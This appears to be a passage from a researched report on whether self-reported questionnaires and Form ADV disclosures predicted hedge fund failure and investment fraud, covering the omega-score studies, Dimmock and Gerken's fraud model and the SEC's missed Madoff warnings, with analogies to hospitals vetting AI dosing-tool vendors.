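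Most items in the reports did not measurably help predict which funds would fail. Neither the choice of auditor nor the use of outside pricing had a significant effect on survival, although the auditor dominates the later score. Refusing to answer a question made no difference, and neither did a past legal problem by itself. Unexpectedly, funds with strong payment controls had a higher risk of failure. The paper's explanation is that funds with good controls tend to be large and may stop reporting to databases by choice.

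Some funds had a manager who had misrepresented the past, and also had assets or returns that the investigators could not verify or that another source contradicted. These funds' hazard of failure was about 4.5 times that of otherwise similar funds, and the result remained significant after correcting for the some 20 variables tested. Unverified or contradicted figures had no significant effect when there was no misrepresentation.

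This makes sense because either problem alone can have an innocent explanation. A fund may have unverifiable assets because its administrator is slow to reply or its auditor refuses to talk, and a manager may forget an old lawsuit. Innocent explanations are less convincing when the same fund has both problems. However, the result probably rests on few funds. If the two problems were unrelated, between 4% and 7% of the 282 funds in the model, or about 11 to 19, would have had both.

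The investigators could not have found this combination by reading the form, since both parts come from comparing the manager's account with someone else's. The June draft also tested whether anything else about a fund indicated that its manager was misrepresenting the past. The lack of a major auditor was the only sign, and it was significant in just one of two models. Poor recall in interviews, refused questions and disputed figures did not predict misrepresentation. Brown and colleagues conclude in the final section of both 2009 versions that a major auditor is "a sufficient statistic for the tendency to tell the truth", which is a far stronger claim than this test supports.

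By contrast, a questionnaire could have collected the auditor and pricing items fairly well. Managers and outside parties disagreed about how the fund priced its portfolio in fewer than 4% of cases, and the databases also list auditors' names. A simple form with both questions would therefore have captured a good part of the later score, at least while managers believed someone would check.

For an AI buyer, the closest equivalents to the auditor question ask about outsiders whom the buyer can name and contact. An example is "Who tested this version of the dosing tool, and may we speak to them?" rather than "Do you test your models thoroughly?" It is much less clear whether a well-known tester would also screen its clients, as do accounting firms, which risk their reputation and sometimes their survival when they take on a fraudulent client.

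### What did failure mean?

The June draft counted a fund as dead when it stopped reporting to the database. The November version is somewhat stricter. Where the information was available, it uses TASS's distinction between funds that closed and funds that only stopped reporting. For funds listed only in CISDM, it uses the date of the last reported return as the date of death.

Some of the deaths may have been harmless to investors. Hedge funds report to the databases partly to attract investors, so a successful fund that accepts no new money has little reason to keep reporting. A fund that did close may have returned everyone's money in an orderly way after two years of mediocre performance. The score may therefore have predicted harmful failures better or worse than the results show. In a later test, the ω-score did not predict fraud, which is a separate outcome.

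A researcher who repeated the study with AI vendors would also have to choose what counts as failure. Business closures and product withdrawals would be easy to record, but predicting which vendors disappear would reveal little about patient safety, because a vendor with a dangerous dosing tool could stay in business for years while a careful competitor ran out of money.

Another limitation is that the ω-score's weights were set using reports from the whole period up to 2008, and the score was then tested against what happened to each fund after its own report. An investor who received a report in 2004 could not have calculated this score, because most of the data behind it did not exist yet. A stricter test would set the weights using one group of funds and apply them to funds investigated later.

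The larger limitation is that the reports came from investigations in which questionnaires were only one part. Nobody compared a score based on the managers' raw answers with the score after checking. The study therefore shows that a paid investigation can produce information with some power to predict failure, but not that an investor could have learned as much from the signed questionnaire alone, without paying the fee and waiting weeks.

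### The earlier score built on Form ADV

An older version of the score appears at first to test self-reported answers alone. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues built it in a 2008 working paper, *Estimating Operational Risk for Hedge Funds*, from the Form ADV filings that most US hedge fund managers had to make in early 2006. No investigator checked these filings for the study. Managers of 16% of the funds reported a past legal or regulatory problem, while investigators found one for 41% of the funds in the later sample. The whole gap can't be attributed to concealment, because investors had chosen the later funds and the two studies did not count exactly the same problems.

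The filings contained useful information. Managers who admitted past problems also reported many more conflicts of interest. For example, 73% of their funds had a related broker or dealer, compared with 24% of other funds. In a canonical correlation analysis, the method also used in the later study, the highest correlation between the disclosures and database traits was 0.42.

The two versions of the ω-score keep different totals. The due diligence version adds up items from the investigation. The earlier Form ADV version adds up the database traits and uses the disclosures only to set the weights, so the score contains none of the managers' answers. This choice was practical, because a court overturned the filing rule in June 2006 and complete filings existed for only one point in time, while the database traits were available for many years.

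| | Form ADV version (2008) | Due diligence version (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disclosures | Managers' own filings | Investigators' reports |
| Highest correlation with database traits | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| What the score adds up | Database traits | Items from the reports |
| Definition of failure | The database records that the fund liquidated | Liquidation where recorded, otherwise the end of reporting |
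| Effect of the score when returns are volatile | Stronger | Weaker |

The Form ADV version of the score predicted failure more convincingly. The survival test covered 9,180 funds, excluding funds of funds, and counted a fund as failed only if it gave liquidation as its reason for leaving the database. The score's t-statistic was 5.27. According to the working paper, half of the funds with a score above one were dead within just over 50 months. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (2009) concluded in the published article, *Estimating Operational Risk for Hedge Funds*, that operational risk was more significant than financial risk in explaining failure.

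However, the main predictor of failure here was a low incentive fee, which is the manager's share of the profits. It had a loading of −0.88, and no other trait came close. Low past returns and low volatility also raised the score. It isn't surprising that funds with poor returns and managers who could not charge much tended to close, and an investor could see all of this without asking any questions. The disclosures fit the interpretation less well than the paper suggests. Among them, receiving research from brokers had the largest loading, −0.70. The paper treats this as a conflict of interest, and it was more common among funds with past problems, but it was associated with a lower score.

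The results for individual strategies also depended on the details of the model. *Estimating Operational Risk for Hedge Funds* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, January 2008), an earlier draft, controlled for a fund's age, while the May draft controlled for its volatility instead. In both drafts, the score predicted failure when all strategies were taken together. Among the ten individual strategies, the score was significant for five in the January draft and six in the May draft, but only three strategies were significant in both.

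The two versions also differ on volatility. In the Form ADV version, operational risk was most dangerous at volatile funds, which the paper compares to rogue trading, where weak controls let someone take enormous bets. In the due diligence version, it was most dangerous at funds with steady returns, which the paper attributes to smoothing. Both explanations are reasonable, and both kinds of fund exist, but a theory that can explain either result gives an investor little help in deciding which funds to worry about. The opposite results also suggest that the two ω-scores measure different things.

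## Can fraud be predicted from what investment firms must disclose?

A hedge fund can close without any wrongdoing, so predicting closures is not the same as predicting fraud. *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012) tested whether investment firms' answers on Form ADV, the SEC's compulsory disclosure, could predict which firms would defraud their clients. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases.

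No investigator checked the answers for the study, so it comes much closer than the hedge fund reports to testing a questionnaire on its own. The answers helped predict fraud, but only about one flag in 20 was for a firm with a known fraud.

Most of the numbers below come from *Finding Bernie Madoff* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2011), an earlier draft that includes more of the working. Madoff ran an $18 billion Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, until it collapsed in December 2008. His firm was among those that had to file the form.

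### Matching forms to frauds

At the time, US law required investment advisers to file Form ADV if they managed more than $25 million and had at least 15 US clients. Dimmock and Gerken obtained every filing from August 2001 to July 2006, including those of firms that had since closed. The filings covered 13,853 advisers, who controlled more than $32 trillion. They used each firm's current form on August 1 of each year, which gave them 53,994 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm in one year).

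They then searched the SEC's legal actions up to July 2010 for frauds that harmed advisers' clients, so the record of who committed fraud came from the regulator and not from the firms. They left out offences that made money for the clients, such as insider trading.

The study dated each fraud by when it happened, not by when the SEC found it. For example, K.W. Brown & Company bought securities, waited to see how they performed, then kept the winners and gave the losers to its clients. The fraud began in September 2002. SEC examiners uncovered it in March 2003, but the firm continued the fraud for another year. The study used the firm's August 2002 form to predict the start of the fraud and its August 2003 form to predict the continuation, so a long fraud counts more than once.

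### Which answers predicted fraud?

The study used a probit model, a standard way of estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event:

probability of fraud in the next year = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is an item from the form, usually 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each b is the weight that best fits the record of frauds, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Unlike the ω-score's weights, these were fitted to the outcome investors care about.

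Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) repeated the exercise with filings from 2000 to 2015, which more than doubled the number of firm-years to 128,468. Farizo (2020), in *Essays on Financial Institutions and Advisors*, includes the follow-up as a chapter. The two studies agree on most of the disclosures:

| What the firm disclosed | 2001–2006 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Past regulatory violation | More fraud | More fraud |
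| Past civil or criminal violation | More fraud | More fraud |
| Pays others to refer clients | More fraud | More fraud |
| Trades with its clients or has a stake in what it recommends | More fraud | More fraud |
| Many clients are agents, such as pension fund managers | More fraud | More fraud |
| Large average account | Less fraud | Less fraud |
| In-house broker | More fraud | No clear link |
| Chief compliance officer has no other job | No clear link | Less fraud |
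| Has custody of clients' assets | No clear link | No clear link |
| Accepts "soft dollars" | No clear link | No clear link |

Trading with clients is a conflict of interest and gives a dishonest firm a way to steal. Gintel Asset Management bought shares for itself and sold them to its clients at slightly higher prices on the same day. Paid referrals may matter because a Ponzi scheme needs a constant supply of new investors. Using an in-house broker removes an outside broker who might notice something odd, and K.W. Brown's fraud depended on its in-house broker.

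The results on custody and soft dollars are more surprising. A firm that holds its clients' assets can steal them more easily, but the SEC also required such firms to undergo audits with at least one unannounced visit a year, so the two effects may cancel out. Soft dollars are research or other benefits that a broker gives an adviser in return for clients' trades, usually at higher commissions. They also create a conflict of interest, but most honest firms accepted them, so knowing that a firm accepted them did little to help distinguish honest firms from dishonest ones.

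Past violations were among the strongest predictors of fraud, even though many were trivial. Firms had to report their affiliates' violations as well as their own. One hedge fund manager disclosed a criminal conviction because an executive at an affiliated broker had assaulted someone in a bar fight. Another disclosed a violation because its owner's Japanese subsidiary had broken Tokyo Stock Exchange rules. Fewer than 4% of the firms that reported past violations had a previous fraud. Dimmock and Gerken think that even minor violations may indicate weak controls or unethical managers, although large financial groups also have more affiliates and so more to report.

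The useful questions covered facts about a firm's history, income and clients, many of which a third party could confirm. Hardly any called for the firm to describe how good its controls were. A firm might not realise that paying for referrals would count against it, but an AI vendor can easily guess the preferred answer to "Do you monitor your model for abnormal behaviour?"

Under the weights in Farizo's chapter, a single answer also changes the estimated chance of fraud only a little. A hypothetical firm with a 0.5% chance of committing fraud in the next year would have a chance of about 1.2% if it had a past regulatory violation. If it also paid for referrals and traded with its clients, the chance would be about 3.5%. That is seven times the starting risk, but the firm would still very probably not commit fraud that year.

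### How many of the flags were right?

Fraud is so rare that no firm's predicted chance of committing it reached 50%, and a 50% cutoff would have flagged no firms. Dimmock and Gerken instead set the cutoff so that the model flagged 5% of the firm-years that had no fraud, then counted how many frauds it flagged.

| | Fraud | No known fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 2,673 | 2,823 |
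| Not flagged | 367 | 50,804 | 51,171 |
| Total | 517 | 53,477 | 53,994 |

The sensitivity was 150 out of 517, or 29%. The base rate was 517 out of 53,994, or just under 1%. The precision was

150 / (150 + 2,673) ≈ 5.3%

So fraud was about five and a half times as likely in flagged firm-years, but almost 95% of the flags were false alarms as far as anyone knows. Clean firm-years were about 100 times as common as fraudulent ones, so even a small error rate produced thousands of false alarms.

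The model is useful for ranking firms by fraud risk. If the SEC had inspected 2,823 firm-years at random, it would have expected to find about 27 with a fraud. Inspecting the same number flagged by the model would have found 150. The flagged firms also included large frauds. They accounted for 41% of the money that clients lost, although this figure excludes the huge Madoff and Stanford frauds and caps other extreme losses.

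These predictions are far too inaccurate to decide who is guilty. A regulator that punished every flagged firm would be wrong about 19 times in 20 and would miss 71% of the frauds. Passing is also weak evidence of honesty, since the chance of fraud is 0.72% among firms that pass, compared with 0.96% among all firms.

Avoiding a firm is a much milder response than punishing it, and Dimmock and Gerken found that avoiding high-risk firms would have cost investors little. They matched 3,123 of the firms to databases of hedge funds, mutual funds and institutional portfolios. Funds from high-risk firms did not charge lower fees or earn better risk-adjusted returns, and the hedge funds among them earned worse ones. Investors also had thousands of other funds to choose from, though honest firms flagged by mistake would have lost business. A hospital with only three suppliers of a dosing tool to choose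 from can tolerate fewer false alarms.

The draft also estimates that avoiding the flagged firms would have saved investors more than $4 billion, while filling in the forms cost at most $500 million, assuming nine hours per form at $1,000 an hour. The $4 billion figure is generous because it assumes that somebody builds the model and that investors act on it. A dishonest firm might also replace cautious clients with less cautious ones.

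### Did the model work on new cases?

A model can look accurate because its weights fit the quirks of the cases used to build it. To check for this, the authors split the firms at random into ten groups, estimated the weights from nine, and predicted fraud in the tenth. They repeated this with each group held out in turn. On average, the model flagged 143 frauds in this test instead of 150, so quirks accounted for little of its accuracy.

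The random groups all come from the same years, but a buyer has to predict future fraud. In a second test, Dimmock and Gerken used forms from 2006 to predict frauds between September 2007 and July 2010. The model flagged a slightly higher share of these frauds than of the original ones, without more false alarms, but the test included few frauds.

A third test came closest to what an investor could have done at the time. The SEC then published only each firm's latest form, so the test used current forms and frauds the SEC had already discovered to estimate the weights. It flagged 25.9% of the next year's frauds at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding the older forms raised this to 31.4%. An investor could therefore have got most of the benefit from public information, but would have had to download thousands of web pages one at a time and extract the answers.

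The follow-up is a stricter test of whether the result lasts, because it applies the weights from the 2012 article, unchanged, to later years. Between 2007 and 2011, the model flagged about 20% of frauds, with a false positive rate below 5%. The results for 2012 to 2015 were unstable because there were few known frauds.

The drop from 29% to about 20% has several possible explanations. The early years included many cases of mutual fund late trading, in which funds let favoured investors trade after the day's price was set. These cases were easy to predict because they happened at large mutual fund firms. The scandal is unlikely to recur. Regulation also changed after the financial crisis, and firms may have behaved differently once the SEC made more of the forms available. Farizo and the other two authors could not rule out chance. 20% is probably a better guide than 29% for anyone applying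 old weights to new firms.

The authors also estimated new weights from the full 2000–2015 data. The table below gives the results for different groups and types of fraud, each at a false positive rate of about 5%. The base rates and precision follow from the counts in Farizo's chapter.

| What the model predicted | Frauds flagged | Sensitivity | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fraud, all firms | 341 of 1,260 | 27.1% | 0.98% | 5.1% |
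| Any fraud, firms with no past violations | 89 of 673 | 13.2% | 0.66% | 1.7% |
| Frauds that began in the next year | 68 of 228 | 29.8% | 0.18% | 1.0% |
| Firm-wide fraud | 232 of 1,133 | 20.5% | 0.88% | 3.5% |
| Fraud by a rogue employee | 154 of 249 | 61.8% | 0.19% | 2.3% |

The first row is very close to the original result. The third row matters to investors who want to leave before a fraud starts. The model caught about the same share of new frauds as of all frauds, but because new frauds are so rare, only about 1% of its flags were correct. Much of the precision in the first row comes from frauds that were already under way.

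### What if a firm has nothing to disclose?

The model was much worse at predicting fraud at firms with no past violations. It flagged only 13.2% of their frauds, and 1.7% of its flags on these firms were correct. These firms were safer on average, but they still accounted for more than half of the known fraud (673 of 1,260 fraudulent firm-years).

Without the model, an investor could have caught nearly half of the fraud by flagging every firm that disclosed a past violation, by itself or an affiliate. This rule would have caught 587 of the 1,260 fraudulent firm-years, or 47%, but it would have flagged about a fifth of all firms. About 2.3% of the flags would have been correct, less than half the model's precision. The model used firms' other answers to narrow this long list.

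The weak result for firms with clean records is a problem for buyers of AI, because many AI vendors are young. A company that has sold a dosing tool for 18 months may have no regulatory record. The buyer would then learn nothing from asking about past violations and would have to rely on the kinds of answers that predicted fraud less well.

### Rogue employees and dishonest firms

The model flagged 62% of fraud by rogue employees, who deceived the firm as well as its clients, but only 21% of firm-wide fraud, which senior executives ran or knowingly let continue. The 2011 draft also found firm-wide fraud harder to predict than fraud in general, and its model flagged 24% of firm-wide cases.

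Farizo's chapter gives a plausible reason. Executives who plan to steal can choose policies that make detection less likely, whereas a rogue employee has to work within the firm's existing controls. Executives also control what goes on the form. If an employee steals without the managers' knowledge, the managers have no fraud to hide when they complete the form, so they may describe the firm's weaknesses accurately.

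Firm size may explain part of the difference. Rogue-employee fraud was more common at firms with more assets, which tend to have more staff and therefore more people who could commit fraud. Flagging a large firm with many minor violations may be correct even if its employees are as honest as those elsewhere.

The form worked better for predicting fraud by rogue employees than firm-wide fraud, which was the more important problem. Firm-wide frauds made up 83% of the cases at registered advisers and had a median loss of $3.2 million, compared with $1.3 million for frauds by rogue employees. If AI vendors behave the same way, a questionnaire would be better at finding a firm where an engineer could quietly widen an agent's permissions than one whose managers had decided to skip the safety tests. This is only an analogy, since nobody has run the comparison for AI.

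### Why didn't the ω-score predict fraud?

Dimmock and Gerken also rebuilt the Form ADV version of the ω-score and tested whether it predicted later fraud. They found no significant relation. The estimate was negative, so funds with high scores had, if anything, slightly less fraud.

This doesn't contradict the finding that the same form can predict fraud, because the score adds up fund traits such as fees and past returns, not the managers' answers. Those traits may predict that a fund will soon close without predicting theft. The two teams also defined problems differently. Only 6 of the 126 advisers that Brown and colleagues had classed as having legal or regulatory problems had a case of fraud.

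The failed replication is therefore stronger evidence about what the score measures than about the value of written answers. A rating built to predict one kind of trouble can be useless for predicting another, even if both are called operational risk. Dimmock and Gerken did not test the version of the score based on investigators' reports, so its relation to fraud is unknown.

### Frauds that nobody found

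All these figures treat a firm as clean unless the SEC took action against it. This is a serious limitation because frauds often last for years before they come to light, and some never do. In the 2011 draft, the median fraud ran for five and a half years before the SEC's first legal filing. A typical fraud that began in summer 2005 would have come to light around the end of 2010, after the authors had stopped collecting cases.

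Undetected fraud could make the model look worse or better than it is, and no data can show which. Suppose, for illustration, that another 517 fraudulent firm-years went undetected, as many as were detected. If the model flagged 29% of these too, 150 of its apparent false alarms were really frauds, and its precision was nearly 11% instead of 5.3%. But the undetected fraudsters may have escaped because they looked like honest firms on paper. If the model flagged only 5% of the undetected cases, its precision was about 6%, and its sensitivity to all fraud was only 17%.

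Examiners may look harder at firms with past violations. They would then find more fraud at those firms even if it were equally common elsewhere, and past violations would seem more informative than they are. Closer scrutiny should also end frauds sooner, so Dimmock and Gerken checked how long the frauds lasted. Frauds at firms with past violations were not significantly shorter. The follow-up also found that a past regulatory violation made no clear difference to whether an existing fraud continued into the next year.

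Firms with a previous fraud were less likely to keep a new one going, which is weak evidence that regulators watched them more closely. Other past violations didn't show this pattern, so extra scrutiny probably doesn't explain most of the value of past violations in predicting fraud. These tests cover only frauds that somebody eventually caught, so they can't settle the question.

Any study that compares paperwork with outcomes has the same weakness. In a study of AI vendors, the vendor with the worst incident reporting might appear to have the best record.

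### Why Form ADV is an unusually good questionnaire

Registered advisers had to file Form ADV and update it at least once a year. They all answered the same questions, including 24 about past offences, so researchers could compare thousands of firms over time. A false statement to the SEC could lead to legal action, and lying would have been risky because many of the answers concerned court cases and sanctions that the regulator already knew about.

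Few AI questionnaires have all these features, but the lack of a record of outcomes is a bigger obstacle. Dimmock and Gerken could learn which answers predicted fraud only because the SEC had documented hundreds of cases. Without that record, someone reading a single form would have had to guess which answers mattered, and might well have worried about custody and ignored the bar fight.

Even a compulsory form misses firms that don't have to file it. Of the 981 fraud cases in the follow-up, 342 were at unregistered advisers. Some registered firms also lied to their clients despite the law. Farizo's chapter counts 161 cases of misrepresentation among them, a category that includes falsely denying past sanctions.

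### Warning signs that need no answers

Bollen and Pool (2012), in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, tried to detect fraud from the monthly returns that hedge funds report to databases, without asking the firms anything. They looked for patterns such as too few losses, the same figure appearing too often, or suspiciously few results just below zero. According to Luce (2019), in *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud*, an early version of the study compared 195 funds that had faced SEC action or investor lawsuits with 8,575 others. Among funds charged with reporting violations, 51% had returns that looked random, compared with 23% of funds with no known problem.

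The authors then combined the flags into one score. Bilney's (2013) digest of the article, *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, reports that almost half of the funds with reporting violations scored higher than 90% of the problem-free funds. That is a sensitivity of nearly 50% at a false positive rate of 10%. If the numbers of funds with and without violations were roughly those in the early version, at most about one flagged fund in ten would have had a known violation. Bollen said in Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010) that flagged funds with no known problem might be frauds that nobody had charged yet.

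These results are not directly comparable with those from Form ADV, because Bollen and Pool judged each fund on its whole history rather than year by year. The managers also report the returns themselves and could learn to fake them more convincingly, but it is harder to invent years of natural-looking numbers than to give a false answer on a form. The main drawback is that suspicious returns appear only after someone has begun to falsify them, whereas some Form ADV answers pointed to firms that had not yet started.

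## Did anyone act on the warning signs?

A warning protects an investor only if the investor acts on it. Most hedge fund money went to funds with strong past returns, regardless of operational risk. The SEC received warnings about Bernard Madoff for 16 years but never made the outside check that would probably have exposed him.

### Where the money went

In their study of the 2006 Form ADV filings, Brown and colleagues measured how much new money each hedge fund attracted in a year, relative to its assets. Funds that had ranked higher for returns the year before attracted more. A fund's ω-score made no significant difference to how much it attracted, and investors responded just as strongly to high returns at funds with high scores.

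The flows can't show how investors responded to the disclosures, because they cover 1994 to 2005, before most of these managers had to file anything. Since this version of the score mainly reflects a low incentive fee, the result mostly means that investors did not avoid a type of fund that few of them would have recognised as risky.

The due diligence sample is a better test, because somebody had paid for a report on each fund. Brown and colleagues tracked new investment for 12 months after the reports and again found that it went to the best past performers, regardless of the ω-score. Relative to their assets, the investigated funds took in more than twice as much new money as other funds of similar size, age and past returns (1.48 against 0.63). Investigated funds with past legal or regulatory problems took in even more (1.68, against 0.74 at similar funds).

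The clients who read the reports may still have acted on them. Each report was for one client, although others could pay to see it, whereas fund flows combine all investors' decisions. If the client decided not to invest but ten investors who had never seen the report bought in, the fund would still grow. Even a fund's largest investor held only 21% of its assets on average. The study has no data on what each client decided, so it cannot show whether the reports changed their minds.

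Clients also had to judge how serious each red flag was. According to Brown and colleagues, all the reports contained red flags of some kind, so a client who rejected every fund with one would have had nothing left to buy.

The timing suggests that many clients were already keen to invest. Inflows and returns both peaked shortly before the typical report was finished. Reports took weeks to prepare, so clients ordered them almost exactly at the peak, when they would have been least receptive to bad news. Some may have needed a report for legal reasons. Brown, Fraser and Liang (2007) point out in *Hedge Fund Due Diligence* that US trust law expects anyone who invests on others' behalf to take reasonable care in choosing and monitoring a manager. Having a report on file helps to prove that care, even if only the summary was read.

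### Did investors know?

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether investors lacked information about operational risk or thought the risk was immaterial. Disclosure could help if investors lacked the information, but another form would change little if they thought the risk was immaterial.

Lenders and business partners seem to have known more. Brown and colleagues found that average borrowing was about 40% lower at funds whose managers had past problems, and still a third lower after they excluded funds of funds, which borrow less. Problem funds were also more likely to have one owner with at least 75% of the management firm, which the researchers attribute to managers with a troubled past struggling to find partners. Both patterns predate the 2006 filings, so if lenders and partners were reacting to the managers' records, they must have relied on other sources.

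These patterns may have other causes. Managers with past problems were much more likely to have a related bank, broker or insurer, and a firm inside a large financial group may have a dominant owner simply because it is a subsidiary. Some managers may also have chosen to borrow less. But lenders plausibly examined managers more closely than investors did, because a lender can lose heavily if a fund collapses and does not share in the gains as an investor does.

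Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the due diligence reports, since at least one interested party had the information each time. Some investors did act on it. Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund firm, collapsed in September 2006 after losing bets on energy prices. Brown, Fraser and Liang cite a press account of an investor who had withdrawn, despite a large financial penalty, after reading a due diligence report completed more than a year earlier. The report found that no independent administrator verified the returns, risk controls were inadequate and the firm charged its own expenses to the fund.

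Other investors could have noticed a different warning. Amaranth does not appear to have filed Form ADV in February 2006. Brown and colleagues believe it claimed an exemption for firms with fewer than 15 investors. They think the missing form should have been highly informative, but they can't rule out that the remaining investors were fully informed and stayed anyway.

### Sixteen years of warnings about Madoff

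Madoff told clients that he bought shares in large US companies and used options to limit losses, but he did not make the trades. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), by the SEC's inspector general at the time, describes how the agency missed the fraud. Between 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints and knew of two press articles that questioned his unusually steady returns. It carried out three examinations and two investigations.

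Some of the warnings about Madoff were detailed. A 2005 complaint listed about 30 red flags and called it "highly likely" that he was running a Ponzi scheme. In April 2004, SEC examiners had found another warning in an investor's internal emails. Fortune's *How they failed to catch Madoff* (2011) identifies the investor as Renaissance Technologies, one of the world's most successful hedge fund managers. Its staff had used public information to work out that the options market was too small for the trades Madoff described.

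Madoff first told SEC examiners that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". When they asked about his options trading, he said he had stopped using options, which contradicted the emails and the press articles. In 2006 he attributed his returns to his "gut feel" for when the market would rise or fall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. Kotz found that SEC staff repeatedly caught Madoff in contradictions and then accepted his explanations.

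They also came close to checking with outsiders several times:

| When | The chance to check | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds US securities for brokers | Got the records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2003 | A draft letter requesting trading data from the brokers' regulator, NASD | Never sent it, because reviewing the data would take too long |
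| 2005 | A reply from Barclays, which Madoff had said cleared his trades, that his account had no recent activity | Did not follow up |
| Investigation opened in 2006 | A report from NASD that Madoff held no options on a particular date | Took no further steps |
| Same investigation | A draft letter to the European firms that supposedly traded with him | Decided not to send it |

The first row shows how easily verification can turn into self-attestation, since the SEC asked for an independent organisation's records but let Madoff supply them. Two other rows are more troubling because outside evidence arrived and contradicted Madoff's statements, but nobody pursued it.

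In 2006 Madoff gave the SEC his DTC account number and assumed that a phone call would expose him, but nobody checked the account. He later said, "I thought it was the end, game over," according to the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

Consultants for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) later compared Madoff's trade confirmations with DTC's records for 14 large US stocks on January 26, 2005. The confirmations to a single client fund showed holdings of 35,682,300 shares. DTC's records showed that his firm held 90,200, about one share for every 400 he claimed, and most of those probably belonged to a separate part of his business.

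DTC's records alone would not have settled the matter on days when Madoff claimed to have moved a client's whole portfolio into US Treasury bills, which foreign institutions could also hold. The consultants found another discrepancy in trading data from March 2005. In the stocks they checked, the trading volume Madoff reported to one client was 2 to 12 times what he had reported to the market for his entire firm.

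Kotz found no evidence of bribery or improper influence. The examination teams were inexperienced and focused on a different offence, front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its customers' orders. Investigators were sceptical of the most detailed complaint almost from the start. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, one team thought it could face legal liability for contacting the funds that invested with Madoff. Two teams examined him at the same time without knowing about each other until Madoff told one of them.

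Many private firms did better with less power. Kotz reports that they did basic due diligence, doubted that Madoff's strategy could produce his returns and decided not to invest. They could not have repeated the consultants' trading analysis, because only regulators and market operators had the data. But they could look for the counterparties to his options trades, and they found no sign of any. They could also look up his auditor. Brown and colleagues note that a "strip mall accountant" audited a $17 billion fund, and that some people kept giving Madoff money even when they understood such weaknesses.

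The SEC's failed examinations made matters worse. When potential clients hesitated, Madoff told them the SEC had examined his firm, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them. They had no way of knowing that the examiners had never confirmed any trades. AI buyers face a similar risk if a vendor advertises that other hospitals have reviewed its product, since those hospitals may only have read the vendor's questionnaire answers.

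Bayou, a group of hedge funds that collapsed in 2005, parted with its real auditor and then hid its losses with the help of Richmond-Fairfield Associates, a sham accounting firm that Bayou's own finance chief had set up. Bayou would have readily named the firm on a questionnaire that asked for its auditor. To discover the problem, an investor would have had to look up who ran the firm or ask to speak to some of its other clients. The advice to prefer questions about named outsiders therefore helps only if the buyer confirms that the outsider exists and is independent.

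### Was checking too expensive?

A request to DTC would have cost little, so cost doesn't explain the SEC's failure. Cost is a more serious obstacle for investors who have to check dozens of funds. Brown, Fraser and Liang estimate that prudent due diligence costs $50,000 to $100,000 per hedge fund, compared with $12,500 for a report from HedgeFundDueDiligence.com. They cite a handbook that recommends 75 to 100 hours of work before investing. Princeton University's investment company spent at least 400 hours on each fund, then about 70 hours a year.

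The three authors argue that small funds of funds can't afford due diligence. A fund of funds with $20 million in assets and a 1.5% management fee earns $300,000 a year, while checking ten hedge funds would cost at least $500,000. About 35% of US funds of funds had less than $20 million in assets. If due diligence improves returns and only large funds of funds can pay for it, the large ones should perform better.

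They did. Using data from 1995 to 2006, the study sorted funds of funds into fifths by size each month and compared their returns after fees. It did the same for ordinary hedge funds:

| | Smallest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds of funds, annual return | 7.45% | 9.25% | 8.90% | 9.54% | 10.14% |
| Funds of funds, risk-adjusted return | 4.72% | 6.46% | 6.61% | 6.90% | 6.77% |
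| Hedge funds, annual return | 14.47% | 14.63% | 12.87% | 11.50% | 11.03% |

The largest funds of funds beat the smallest by 2.69 percentage points a year. Among hedge funds, the smallest did better, so size doesn't help every kind of fund. The authors conclude that due diligence is an important source of returns.

But the study didn't measure how much any fund of funds spent on due diligence, or whether it rejected any hedge funds as a result. It used size as a stand-in for due diligence, and size brings other advantages. A large fund of funds can spread its rent and legal bills over more assets, negotiate lower fees and get into hedge funds that turn small investors away. Skilled managers also attract money, so some of these funds may have become large because they performed well.

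The supporting evidence is that 42% of the largest funds of funds used a well-known auditor, compared with 24% of the smallest. "Well known" meant only that more than one other fund used the same firm. These firms audited the funds of funds themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of how carefully the funds of funds checked the hedge funds they invested in.

Almost all of the difference in risk-adjusted returns is between the smallest fifth of funds of funds and the next fifth. Above that, returns barely rise with size. This would fit a fixed cost that only the smallest funds can't afford, but due diligence is just one such cost and may not be the decisive one. Ten reports at $12,500 each would cost $125,000, a heavy but possible expense for a fund of funds earning $300,000.

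Stephen Brown later went further, saying that funds that could afford due diligence did better and that this "accounts for most of the gains" from size among funds of funds, according to NYU Stern's *Prof. Stephen Brown is featured for his research on operational risk* (2012). Due diligence may plausibly pay for itself, particularly for large investments, but these returns don't establish that it does, because a fund that can afford due diligence may not do it.

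### Did having to disclose change what funds did?

Disclosure could work even if investors ignore it, if having to disclose makes managers behave better. Colleen Honigsberg, a law professor at Stanford, tested this in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (2019). The paper covers the start of the 2006 filing rule, the court decision that ended it, and a similar rule introduced after the financial crisis. Honigsberg looked for signs of misreporting in funds' published returns and compared funds that these changes affected with funds that they did not.

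Misreporting fell when funds had to register. Honigsberg attributes this largely to the disclosure requirements, which seem to have prompted some funds to improve their internal governance, for example by hiring or switching auditors. A manager who has to name an auditor on a public form has a reason to find a respectable one, even if few investors read the form.

This is the best evidence here that a questionnaire can make firms safer without detecting anything. It is indirect, because a manager who learned to falsify returns more carefully would also appear to improve. The effect also came from a legal duty to a regulator that could inspect the firm and punish false statements. An AI vendor sending a private form to one hospital faces much less pressure.

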